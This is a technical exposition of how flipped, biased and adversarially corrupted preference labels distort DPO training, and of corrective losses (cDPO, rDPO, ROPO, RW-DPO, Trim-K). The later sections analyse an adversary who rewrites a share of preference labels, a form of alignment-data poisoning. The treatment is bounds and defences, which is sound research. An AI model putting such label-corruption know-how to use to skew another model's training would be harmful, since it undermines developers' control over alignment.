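Annotators sometimes mark the wrong response as better. In the standard model of these errors, every Bradley–Terry label is flipped with the same probability ε, regardless of the prompt and responses. If ε is below 1/2, the better response still wins most of its comparisons, but it wins less often than it would without noise. This changes DPO's implicit rewards, which depend on how often each response wins.

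### What flips do to a preference probability

Suppose the better response wins with probability p before any flips. It wins afterwards if it won originally and its label survived, which has probability p(1 − ε), or if it lost and a flip reversed the label, which has probability (1 − p)ε. The sum of the two is

$$q=(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon$$

Flips therefore multiply the probability's distance from 1/2 by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74, and the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05. The following table gives the log-odds after flips for several differences in gold reward. Each difference equals the log-odds before flips.

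| Gold reward difference | Log-odds at ε = 0.1 | Log-odds at ε = 0.2 | Log-odds at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 2.19 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

When a share ε of the labels is flipped at random, small reward differences inferred from them are multiplied by about 1 − 2ε. Large ones cannot exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), because even a response that should always win loses a share ε of its comparisons. At a flip rate of 20%, a reward difference of 8 looks almost the same as a difference of 4.

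According to a theorem in *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), DPO's minimizer implies a preference probability of p + (1 − 2p)ε, the q above, when data is unlimited and the flip rate ε is below 1/2. This probability differs from the clean probability p by 2ε|p − 1/2|, or 0.16 in the example with p = 0.9.

More data cannot remove this shift. The standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 0.23 with 100 labels on that pair and 0.023 with 10,000, but in both cases the estimate centers on 1.05 instead of 2.20. The finite-sample bounds for clean data limit only the random part of the error. Flips add a bias, which soon exceeds the random part as the number of labels grows.

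### The policy that flipped labels produce

In the example with three responses, the gold rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform and β is 1. Before flips, the probability is 0.731 that A beats B, 0.731 that B beats C, and 0.881 that A beats C. A flip rate of 0.2 reduces these probabilities to 0.639, 0.639 and 0.728. If the data contain the three pairs equally often, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss has an implicit reward gap of 0.52 between A and B and between B and C, compared with 1 without flips.

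| Labels | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Gold reward | Regularized objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.58 | 1.31 |
| Bradley–Terry, then 20% flipped | 0.514 | 0.305 | 0.181 | 1.33 | 1.25 |

The gold reward falls by 0.25, but the regularized objective falls by only 0.06 because the new policy also stays closer to the reference. The new policy is exactly the regularized optimum for β = 1.92, so the flips have the same effect here as nearly doubling β. Training on the flipped labels with β = 0.52 would restore the right policy. This works only because the gold rewards are evenly spaced. In general, flips shrink large reward differences more than small ones, which changing β cannot undo.

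The flipped labels also no longer fit a Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds of A over B and of B over C now add up to 0.57 + 0.57 = 1.14, but the log-odds of A over C are 0.99. Wills and colleagues call this kind of mismatch a positive triangle-curl. No policy can match all three probabilities, even with a separate score for every response, so DPO's fit is a compromise between them.

Liang and colleagues overlook this in the proof of their theorem. They minimize the expected loss on each pair separately, which assumes that one policy can reach all the minima together. In the example, the theorem predicts probabilities of 0.639 for the neighboring pairs and 0.728 for A against C, but DPO's minimizer gives 0.628 and 0.740. The gap grows with the reward range. With gold rewards of 8, 4 and 0, the theorem predicts 0.79 and 0.80, but the minimizer gives 0.72 and 0.87.

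The formula is exact if the comparisons never form a loop and the policy is flexible enough to fit each pair. Many datasets have only one pair per prompt, so loops within a prompt may be rare. Where loops exist, the flips also make the policy DPO learns depend on how often each pair appears, which doesn't happen with clean Bradley–Terry labels.

If the labels were always correct before the flips, the flips can improve the result. Always-correct labels push DPO toward always answering A, which has a regularized objective of 0.90. After 20% of the labels are flipped, each better response wins 80% of its comparisons, so the loss has a finite minimum. The resulting policy gives A a probability of 0.66 and has an objective of 1.31, which equals the optimum to two decimal places. This match is luck, because always-correct labels don't depend on the size of the reward differences.

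### Conservative DPO

Conservative DPO, or cDPO, makes this accidental benefit deliberate. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues credit it to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's authors. It applies label smoothing, a technique from classification that treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right. Let z be the labelled winner's lead in implicit reward and L(z) = −log σ(z) the ordinary DPO loss. The cDPO loss is

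$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L(z)+\varepsilon\,L(-z)\;=\;L(z)+\varepsilon z$$

The two sides are equal because L(−z) = L(z) + z. The second form is the ordinary DPO loss plus a penalty proportional to the winner's lead. For a single label, the loss is minimized at a finite lead, where the policy's predicted preference probability is 1 − ε. At ε = 0.1, this lead is 2.20. Like IPO, cDPO therefore prevents a response that happened to win its only comparison from gaining an infinite lead.

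The label smoothing in cDPO doesn't correct the bias, because it has the same effect on the expected loss as flipping the labels again. If the data have a flip rate of 0.2 and cDPO uses the same value, the factor 0.6 applies twice, and a clean probability of 0.9 becomes 0.644 instead of 0.74. In the three-response example, A's probability falls to 0.44 and the regularized objective to 1.17, compared with 1.25 for plain DPO on the same labels.

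Liang and colleagues call a loss noise-tolerant if label flips don't change its minimizer, and they point out that cDPO has this property only at ε = 0.5. At that setting the loss doesn't depend on the labels, so the policy stays at the reference. Their printed formula for cDPO swaps the two weights, which would train the policy to prefer the response labelled as the loser.

The smoothing value can also differ from pair to pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) replaces 1 − ε with a soft label, which estimates the probability that people prefer one response and can be based, for instance, on several annotators' votes. The update on a pair is then zero when the policy's predicted probability equals the soft label. If the soft labels equal the true Bradley–Terry probabilities, cDPO has the same minimizer as DPO with unlimited clean data.

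When votes are flipped at a known rate ε, the soft labels must first be corrected from the observed share s to (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.2, this turns an observed share of 0.74 into the true share of 0.9. The paper instead suggests (1 − ε)s + ε(1 − s), the average over possible flips, which gives 0.644 and moves the label further from the true share.

The same paper objects to cDPO on different grounds. Its test problem has 100 actions with steadily increasing rewards and 500,000 training examples concentrated around the 20th and 70th actions. The cDPO policy closely matched the expected distribution but peaked among low-reward actions, while plain DPO moved its probability to high-reward ones. Yet the cDPO result is close to the regularized optimum when the data distribution serves as the reference policy, so the complaint is about the objective. With Bradley–Terry labels, DPO would have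 had the same minimizer, so its training labels probably always marked the likelier winner as preferred.

### The debiased loss

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose robust DPO, or rDPO, which subtracts the opposite label's loss instead of adding it:

$$\hat L_\varepsilon(z)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(z)-\varepsilon\,L(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 0.2 the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. On average over the flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on the clean label. To see why, let z be the lead of the response that won before any flip. With probability 1 − ε the label survives and the loss is the expression above. With probability ε the label flips, and the same expression applies with z and −z exchanged. In the average of the two cases, L(z) has the coefficient

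$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}=1$$

and L(−z) has the coefficient

$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{1-2\varepsilon}=0$$

Only the clean loss L(z) remains, so with unlimited data and the right ε, rDPO has the same minimizer as DPO on clean labels. In the three-response example, it recovers the regularized optimum exactly, even when the compared pairs form a loop, because it corrects the probabilities before fitting the policy to them.

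Since L(−z) = L(z) + z, the rDPO loss equals L(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε). The second term lowers the loss as the winner's lead z grows, whereas the corresponding term in cDPO raises it. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues compare the two methods by their gradient weights. Relative to plain DPO, rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight and cDPO subtracts ε. An update on a flipped label is therefore more harmful under rDPO, but updates on correct labels are stronger too and outnumber the harmful ones.

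The bonus causes trouble in small samples. As the winner's lead grows, L(z) goes to zero while the bonus keeps growing, so the rDPO loss on a single label has no lower limit. The DPO loss also falls as the lead grows, but its gradient weight fades to zero, while the rDPO weight at ε = 0.2 never drops below 0.33. If a policy can fit each pair separately, the rDPO loss on a pair has a finite minimum only if the observed share of wins lies strictly between ε and 1 − ε, or between 20% and 80% for ε = 0.2. A pair with only one label never meets this condition. The theorem for rDPO avoids the problem by limiting the size of the policy's parameters.

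Another loss targets the right policy without paying such a bonus. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues start from it but then set it aside:

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(z)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-z)\big]$$

This loss is the negative log-probability of the observed label under a model that includes the flips. They reject it because its expected value differs from the clean DPO loss, but with unlimited data the two losses have the same minimizer. The loss is smallest when the predicted probability of each noisy label equals the true one, and because q increases with p, the clean probabilities then match as well. The table below compares the gradient weights of the four losses at ε = 0.2.

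| Lead of the labelled winner | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Flip-aware likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

A negative weight moves the policy toward the labelled loser. When the policy strongly favours the labelled loser, the flip-aware likelihood gives the pair almost no weight because the label is a probable flip, whereas rDPO gives it more weight than plain DPO does. The flip-aware loss isn't convex, though, so a policy that is confidently wrong early in training may stay wrong.

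Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that the debiasing recipe also works for other losses. The debiased IPO loss is ordinary IPO with a larger target lead, 1/(2β(1 − 2ε)), plus a constant, and it keeps a finite minimum even with one label per pair. IPO's average target is proportional to 2p − 1, and uniform flips multiply every target by 1 − 2ε. For a policy with separate scores, this has the same effect as dividing β by 1 − 2ε.

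### The cost in data

The error bound for rDPO is the bound for DPO on clean data with an extra factor of 1/(1 − 2ε) in the main term. The proof compares the slope of the loss with its curvature, leaving out the division by 1 − 2ε that both share. L(z) and L(−z) have the same curvature, so the curvature of (1 − ε)L(z) − εL(−z) is 1 − 2ε times that of L(z). The proof's limit on each label's random error does not change, so dividing the slope by this smaller curvature gives the extra factor.

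The sample size needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the error at a fixed sample size, so label flips multiply it by 1/(1 − 2ε)². This factor is about 2.8 at a flip rate of 0.2, 25 at 0.4 and 100 at 0.45. The small log-linear problem with 10 features and a reward range of 4 needs 32 million pairs with clean data, 89 million at a flip rate of 0.2 and 800 million at 0.4. For neural policies, the term that doesn't shrink with more data also grows with the flip rate, because it contains α₂/(γβ(1 − 2ε)).

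None of this applies to plain DPO. Flipped labels bias plain DPO no matter how large the sample is, so 1/(1 − 2ε) does not measure how much label noise harms it.

The factor also understates the cost on lopsided pairs. For a single pair, the number of labels needed to estimate the reward difference to a given accuracy rises by

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,p(1-p)}$$

This equals 1/(1 − 2ε)² only when the two responses have equal rewards.

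| Gold reward difference | Increase in labels at ε = 0.2 | Increase in labels at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 times | 25 times |
| 1 | 3.3 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 5.2 times | 58 times |
| 4 | 26 times | 340 times |
| 8 | 1,300 times | 18,000 times |

Flips increase the number of labels needed so much because they hide the worse response's rare wins. At a difference of 4, those wins make up 1.8% of clean labels. With 20% of labels flipped, they are mixed with ten times as many errors. Estimating this difference to within a standard error of 0.1 then takes about 148,000 labels instead of 5,700. The theorem doesn't show this increase because its bound for clean data already assumes that every label is highly variable. No other loss would avoid the increase, since the formula reflects how much information the flipped labels contain.

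### Not knowing the flip rate

The theorem for rDPO assumes that the developer knows ε. If the true rate is ε but the developer assumes ε′, the corrected distance from 1/2 is the true distance multiplied by (1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε′). For the three responses, a true flip rate of 0.2 and unlimited data give the following policies.

| Assumed flip rate | Probability of A | Gold reward | Regularized objective |
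|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.51 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.28 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.67 | 1.58 | 1.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 1.71 | 1.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 1.91 | 1.12 |
| 0.35 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.90 |

Underestimating the flip rate leaves part of the bias in place, but the result is still no worse than plain DPO. Overestimating it exaggerates every difference. If the assumed rate is above about 0.32, the loss has no finite minimum, and the policy moves toward always answering A, as it does with always-correct labels. Someone who measures only gold reward would see the overestimates as improvements.

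Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation. On dialogue data with an unknown flip rate, they tried four values from 0.1 to 0.4 and measured how often the implicit reward agreed with held-out labels. That measure depends only on which response the policy ranks higher, so all six rows of the table would score the same, because each ranks A above B and B above C. The ordinary DPO loss on held-out labels would also be misleading, because with flipped labels it is lowest for plain DPO.

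The flip-aware likelihood can in principle estimate the flip rate ε together with the policy. A single pair isn't enough, because a win rate of 0.74 fits both p = 0.9 with 20% flips and p = 0.74 with none. The three pairs formed by responses A, B and C can distinguish these cases, because the corrected log-odds for A over B and B over C sum to those for A over C only at the right flip rate. But the gap between 1.14 and 0.99 is small, so a standard test would need about 14,000 labels, split equally among the three pairs, to detect it 80% of the time.

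Repeated labels on a pair with an obvious winner would be more informative about the flip rate ε, because the share of labels favoring the loser is close to ε. The resulting estimate applies to other pairs only if they have the same flip rate. *RE-PO* lists annotator mistakes, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and low-effort or adversarial feedback among the causes of label noise, and these may not affect all pairs equally.

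### Tolerating flips by giving up reward sizes

To avoid estimating ε, Liang and colleagues add a second term, σ(−z), to the DPO loss. This term is the probability that the policy assigns to the opposite label. For a pair with observed win rate q, its expected value is linear in the policy's predicted probability, so it is minimized by predicting a probability of 1 for whichever response wins more often. A flip rate below 50% doesn't change which response that is, so the term by itself is noise-tolerant.

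It does this by discarding the sizes of the reward differences. With or without flips, its minimizer is the infinite lead that always-correct labels produce, not the regularized optimum.

The full ROPO loss keeps some of the DPO term, and a parameter α, set to 14 in the main experiments, sets the relative weight of the new term. Keeping the DPO term makes the minimum finite, but the loss is no longer exactly tolerant to flipped labels. For a pair with p = 0.9, the lead that minimizes the loss is 4.79 on clean labels and 3.32 after 20% of labels are flipped, while the gold reward difference is 2.20. The loss is more appealing for its gradient, which becomes small when the policy strongly favors the response labeled as worse.

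ROPO also discards examples with high loss as probable errors, and a further theorem shows why the DPO loss is a poor way to identify such errors. At the noisy optimum, a label that follows the gold direction has probability q and one that goes against it has probability 1 − q. With p = 0.6 and ε = 0.3, these are 0.54 and 0.46. A policy still in training must be within 0.04 of the noisy optimum on both examples for the loss to be guaranteed to separate them.

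The theorem assumes that every unflipped label follows the gold direction, but Bradley–Terry labels often don't. In this example, 46% of the labels go against the gold direction. Flips account for 18 percentage points, and the other 28 are unflipped minority labels. A filter that removed exactly the labels against the gold direction would therefore remove more valid labels than flipped ones. The remaining labels would always be correct, which causes overfitting.

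### When the ranking survives

A policy trained on data with some flipped labels can still rank answers accurately even when its probabilities are wrong. Im and Li prove that, under certain conditions, the ranking error stays close to zero until the flip rate reaches a threshold. They measure this error as the share of new examples on which the implicit reward does not rank the right answer higher. The size of the right answer's lead does not affect the measure.

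In this setting, every prompt has the same two possible answers, each one token long. The model turns the prompt into an embedding, a vector that represents the text, and training adjusts only the final layer that scores the two answers. The embeddings cluster around one direction for prompts where the first answer is right and around another where the second is right. Each cluster follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. The labels are all correct before the flips.

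Let N be the number of examples, d the dimension of the embeddings, k a measure of how tight the clusters are, and 2φ the angle between their centers. The theorem guarantees a ranking error of at most a constant times exp(−dk²/(5(2 + k))), with probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²), if

$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac12-\left(\frac{16}{m^2}+\frac32\right)\frac{2+k}{k}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}},\qquad m=\frac{k}{5(k+2)}-\cos\varphi-2\sqrt{\delta}$$

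Here δ limits how far training may go, and m must be positive. More data and better-separated clusters raise the threshold toward 50%. A similar result holds when labels are drawn at random with probabilities set by a reward difference, with a correction that shrinks as d grows.

At the start of training, all implicit rewards are zero, so every example has the same gradient weight. The first update adds up the embeddings, with a plus sign if the label favors the first answer and a minus sign if it favors the second. Flips reverse a share ε of the signs, which on average multiplies the sum by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. The ranking of the two answers depends only on that direction. Random variation becomes a problem only when 1 − 2ε is about as small as the sampling noise, so the data requirement grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², as it does for rDPO.

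The conditions are much stricter than the summary suggests. Since k/(5(k + 2)) is always below 1/5, m can be positive only if cos φ is below 1/5, so the two centers must be at least 157 degrees apart. The theorem also requires tan φ to be at most √(log N). Together, these conditions require more than e²⁴ (about 26 billion) examples. The proof also gives weaker error bounds under looser conditions, but those still require about a million examples and centers more than 106 degrees apart.

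Real embeddings share a large common component, which the theorem doesn't allow for. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Im and Li measured an average embedding length of 139.6 and, on the better separated of two tasks, a distance of 18.3 between the two centers, which implies an angle of roughly 8 degrees between them. When each side has the same number of examples, the common component largely cancels out of the first update, so the mechanism can still work where the theorem doesn't apply.

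The theorem also requires extremely short training. For m to be positive, δ must be below 0.01, and the time limit then keeps every implicit reward lead below about 0.01 for DPO, so the loss on an example can fall only from 0.693 to about 0.688. The theorem therefore describes the direction in which a policy first moves, before it is far enough from the reference to gain much reward.

Im and Li also prove, without any of these restrictions on N, k or φ, that the expected ranking errors at flip rates ε and 1 − ε add up to 1. This is because reversing every label reverses every prediction of the trained model. The expected error is therefore exactly 1/2 at a flip rate of 50%, and the curve of error against flip rate is nearly straight around that point.

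Flipped labels can bias DPO's probabilities without changing its rankings. A fully trained policy that matches the flipped probabilities still ranks every compared pair correctly, because q is above 1/2 whenever p is. In the three-response example, the policy trained on flipped labels makes no ranking errors, but it gives the best response a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.67.

Label noise can reverse the ranking of two responses that the data connect only through other responses. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have gold rewards of 8, 6, 4 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, β = 1, and the data compare only A with D, C with D, and B with C. With clean labels, the estimated reward differences for these pairs are 8, 4 and 2, which correctly put A ahead of B by 2. At a flip rate of 0.2, they shrink to 1.39, 1.32 and 0.99. B's lead over D is then 1.32 + 0.99 = 2.31, compared with 1.39 for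 A, so DPO ranks B above A. The policy's probability of A falls from 0.87 to 0.21, even though the better response still wins most of the labels in every pair that the data contain.

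## Theory of disagreement that is not random

A uniform flip rate below 50% weakens every preference without reversing any, which makes it the mildest kind of label error. Real errors can depend on the pair. If annotators usually mistake a confident wrong answer for a good one, most labels on such pairs favour the worse response, and collecting more of them reinforces the error.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that DPO fits the log-odds of the recorded labels even when the amount of noise differs from pair to pair. DPO therefore gives the better response a lower implicit reward than the worse one wherever the recorded labels favor the better response less than half the time. This can happen even when the average flip rate is low. Suppose 10% of pairs have a flip rate of 80% and the rest have none. The average is 8%,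 but most labels on the affected pairs favor the worse response if the better one would win more than half of them without noise.

### A shared preference for length

Suppose response A is short and has a gold reward of 1, while response B is long and has a gold reward of 0. All annotators judge as if the long response deserved 2 extra points. They then prefer A with probability σ(1 − 2) ≈ 0.27 instead of σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The values below assume a uniform reference policy and β = 1.

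| Policy | Probability of A | Gold reward | Regularized objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Optimum for the gold reward | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| DPO with unlimited biased labels | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

DPO ends up worse than the reference policy on both measures, and more data doesn't help. The majority favours A in about 5% of datasets with 11 labels, and in fewer than one in a million datasets with 101 labels.

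Nothing in the exact result has failed here. The labels are perfect Bradley–Terry labels for the reward r* + bℓ, where ℓ is 1 for the long response and 0 for the short one, and b = 2. DPO therefore converges to the optimum of that biased reward:

$$\hat\pi(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r^*(x,y)+b\,\ell(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Lowering β strengthens the bias along with the reward. At β = 0.5, A's probability falls to 0.12.

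The overall share of wrong labels does not distinguish bias from random flips. Suppose the better response's gold reward is higher by 1 in every pair, and the better response is the longer one in half of them. With the length bias, it wins 95% of comparisons when it is longer and 27% when it is shorter, so 39% of all labels go against the gold direction. A uniform flip rate of 26% also gives 39%. DPO still ranks every pair correctly with the uniform flips, but with the bias it reverses the half in which the better response is shorter.

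A shared bias is also harder to detect. Where comparisons form a loop, uniform flips generally produce labels that no single reward fits perfectly, whereas the biased labels still fit one. Held-out labels from the same annotators contain the same bias, so evaluating on them would make the wrong policy look correct.

Comparing annotators with one another doesn't expose it either. *BA-DPO* (2026) tests Group-DRO, which guards against poor results on any one group of annotators, on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from real annotators. Group-DRO changed neither the length of the policy's answers nor the measured length bias, because a bias that everyone shares causes no disagreement between groups.

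### Learning which labels to trust

Errors confined to some pairs are easier to correct, because a policy that learns from the other pairs may contradict them. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, use this to give each comparison its own reliability weight w. Their method, RW-DPO, models the probability of the recorded label as

$$w\,p_\theta+(1-w)(1-p_\theta)$$

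where p_θ is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to that label. A weight of 1 trusts the label, 1/2 ignores it and 0 reverses it. Training starts with ordinary DPO. The method then alternates between lowering the weights of labels that the policy strongly contradicts and retraining the policy with the new weights. A penalty keeps a weight at exactly 1 unless the contradiction is strong enough.

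Luo and colleagues simulated log-linear rewards with 10 or 50 features and 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons. They drew Bradley–Terry labels and flipped some, either at random or mostly on pairs with a high value of a feature that doesn't affect the gold reward. Relative error in the table is the distance between the estimated and true parameters, divided by the length of the true parameter vector. The angle measures only the error in direction, and the direction determines how the policy ranks responses.

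| Flip rate | Random flips: relative error, DPO / RW-DPO | Feature-tied flips: relative error, DPO / RW-DPO | Feature-tied flips: angle, DPO / RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 / 0.23 | 0.41 / 0.27 | 16° / 14° |
| 20% | 0.56 / 0.29 | 0.60 / 0.39 | 24° / 22° |
| 30% | 0.73 / 0.40 | 0.76 / 0.60 | 37° / 36° |
| 40% | 0.87 / 0.61 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 58° / 59° |

With random flips, RW-DPO mainly corrects the shrinkage of reward differences. It hardly changes the direction, which random flips don't bias in this design. The flip-aware likelihood, which assumes one flip rate for all pairs, did almost as well, with an average relative error of 0.385 compared with 0.381 for RW-DPO.

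Label flips that depend on the features turn the estimate away from the correct direction, and RW-DPO reduces this error by only 1 to 3 degrees. At a flip rate of 40%, all the methods fail, with errors of 58 or 59 degrees, compared with 9 degrees for training on the correct labels. If features were spread evenly in all directions, an error of 58 degrees would put about a third of pairs in the wrong order.

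Unlike a preference for length, these flips don't consistently favour responses with more of the feature, because they reverse the label on an affected pair whichever response won. They bias the direction only because the simulated features have a skewed distribution. With features that follow a bell curve, the results resembled those for random flips. The simulations also used a fifth of the data as a validation set with clean labels, which developers rarely have, to choose each method's settings.

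RW-DPO finds errors best when they fall on easy pairs. In a third simulation, the researchers flipped 5% or 10% of labels, all on pairs whose gold rewards differed by at least 3.5. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and only 0.8% of the unflipped labels. PLC-DPO, another recent method that corrects labels pair by pair, found 99% of the flips but also flagged 15% of the unflipped labels. Trimmed logistic regression, an older technique that drops the worst-fitting comparisons, did about as well as RW-DPO, flagging 94% of the flips and 0.4% of the unflipped labels.

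### Flips on close calls

RW-DPO's detection rate fell to 70% when the flips included pairs with reward differences as small as 1.5. This is partly because a flipped label on a pair with similar rewards looks exactly like an ordinary Bradley–Terry label that favors the worse response.

Even someone who knows the gold rewards can't always tell whether a label was flipped. Suppose they know the reward difference d on a pair, and the pair's single label is equally likely to be flipped or not. Luo and colleagues prove that the best possible guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^{|d|}), which is 27% at a difference of 1 and 3% at 3.5.

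Flips are usually less common than that, which makes it harder to conclude that a suspicious label is a flip. At a flip rate of 10%, a label that goes against the gold direction has a 12% chance of being a flip if the rewards differ by 0.2, 23% if they differ by 1, and 79% if they differ by 3.5.

Recovering every flipped label among n comparisons with one label each requires reward differences of order log n. For 60,000 pairs, log n is about 11. At that difference, the worse response wins about once in 60,000 comparisons, so the labels are almost always correct before any are flipped.

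These undetectable flips matter because close calls show the sizes of the reward differences, while clear-cut pairs establish only the ranking. Luo and colleagues conclude that flips on close calls bias every estimator of those sizes.

The convergence theorem for RW-DPO covers only the direction and requires two demanding assumptions. Reward differences must grow faster than log n as the dataset grows, which pushes the labels towards always being correct. The initial DPO fit must also get ever closer to the right direction.

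Flipping a minority of labels can break that second assumption. Suppose the gold reward depends only on accuracy, and the labels are wrong on exactly the pairs where accuracy alone and an equal mix of accuracy and length favour different responses. If the two features are independent and spread evenly in all directions, only 25% of pairs are flipped. On clear-cut pairs, the labels then consistently match the mix. DPO learns the mix, so reweighting starts from a policy that agrees with the wrong labels. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that RW-DPO then stays near the wrong direction.

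### Worst-case bounds

Another approach limits the damage from wrong labels without trying to find them. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) assumes that an adversary can inspect the whole dataset and then choose the labels of up to a share α of the pairs. This assumption covers every possible pattern of error within that share, including accidental ones.

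No method can undo all such changes. If A wins 55% of its comparisons with B, changing 10% of the labels can reduce this to 45%, the same rate we would see with unaltered labels if B were slightly better. The changes can also be concentrated, so if 100 pairs are equally common, changing 1% of all labels is enough to rewrite every label on one pair.

The bounds rest on a simple property of log-linear policies, which Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use to design a defence. Reversing a label adds z, the labelled winner's lead in implicit reward, to the DPO loss. For a log-linear policy, z is a linear function of the parameters, so the extra term has the same slope everywhere:

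$$g^{\mathrm{flip}}-g=\beta v,\qquad v=\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the original pair. The shift βv doesn't depend on the current policy or on how long training has run. Its size, β‖v‖, is the same for either label, so a developer can calculate how much harm reversing each pair's label could do without knowing which labels are wrong. The harm is small if the two responses have similar features and larger if their features are far apart.

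If a share α of labels is wrong, the average gradient can shift by up to α times the largest such vector. More data with the same share of errors leaves this limit unchanged. In Zhou and colleagues' bound, the resulting parameter error is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{\alpha}}{\gamma}+\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where d is the number of features and γ is again the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed reward range. The sampling error on the right goes to zero as n grows, but the corruption error on the left remains. It contains a square root because the wrong labels may all fall on pairs that test a direction the other pairs barely cover.

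If the pairs vary in every direction, with a variance of at least ξ, the corruption error becomes α/(γξ). This error shrinks faster as α falls than it does without the variance condition, but ξ can be at most 1/d in this setup, where d is the number of features. With 100 features and 1% of labels wrong, α/ξ is at least 1.

Both versions of the bound are loose. If the largest implicit reward difference is 4, then γ is 0.0177, and with 1% of labels wrong, √α/γ is 5.6 before any constants. For comparison, parameter vectors in the class are at most 8 apart.

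Correcting for random flips can amplify the effect of other label errors. Suppose a known share ε of labels is flipped at random and an adversary then changes some of the resulting labels. The debiased loss behind rDPO gives every label more influence to offset the flips, which multiplies the error from the adversary's changes by 1/(1 − 2ε), or 1.67 at ε = 0.2. The multiplier disappears if the adversary acts first, because the random flips then dilute the adversary's changes and the correction only restores their original effect. Weng, He and Zhou (2025) later proved stronger guarantees for existing algorithms, including for corruption alone, in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*.

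### Trimming and its price on clean data

Yang and colleagues' defence, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest potential impact β‖v‖ before training. K is an upper limit on the number of wrong labels, and the rule doesn't look at which response won. Let N be the number of pairs, S_K the total impact of the removed pairs and δ the largest impact among those that remain. The gradient's deviation from that of DPO on the full clean dataset has two parts:

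- The clean bias comes from leaving out pairs and is present even if every label is right. It is at most (Kδ + S_K)/N, which never exceeds 4βK/N.
- The surviving attack effect comes from wrong labels among the remaining pairs. It is at most Kδ/(N − K).

Suppose there are 100,000 pairs and K is 10,000. The removed pairs have an average impact of 1.2, and the largest remaining impact is 0.8. The clean bias is then at most 0.20, and the surviving effect is at most 0.09.

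Without trimming, 10,000 wrong labels could shift the gradient by at most S_K/N, or 0.12. The guaranteed total for Trim-K is always larger, because it adds two more terms to S_K/N. Trimming therefore improves the worst case only if its actual clean bias is well below the guaranteed limit, here below about 0.03. That can happen if the removed pairs would have moved the policy in much the same direction as the rest. Yang and colleagues note that their bounds don't rank the methods.

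The bounds here assume that training stays in a bounded region, where the smallest curvature of the loss is μ. If the total gradient deviation is at most Δ, the trained parameters stay within Δ/μ of those from clean DPO at every step, and the KL divergence between the two policies is at most ½(Δ/μ)². These bounds are loose when μ is small. With 384 features and training in every direction, μ is at most 0.0026 for β = 1, so a gradient deviation of 0.1 gives a KL bound of at least about 740. Penalizing movement away from the reference parameters raises the curvature but adds its own bias.

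The measured effects are much smaller. The researchers trained log-linear policies on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit comments, with 30% of the labels reversed. When the reversed labels were on high-impact pairs, trimming cut the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the one trained on clean labels from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the best case for trimming, because it removes such pairs. When the reversals were chosen to steer training towards a particular policy, the divergence was 0.118 with trimming and the penalty combined, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

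When fewer labels are wrong, the defence can do more damage than it prevents. In tests on three datasets, trimming with the penalty beat DPO when 20% to 30% of labels were wrong, but not always at lower rates. K is therefore hard to choose. If it is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method throws away more good data.

### DPO and reward-model learning under corruption

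Zhou and colleagues show that RLHF with a linear reward model and DPO with a log-linear policy both reduce to logistic regression on the labels, so corruption enters both bounds in the same form. The main difference is that the DPO bound requires the data to cover every policy in the class, while the RLHF bound requires coverage only of the policy used for comparison.

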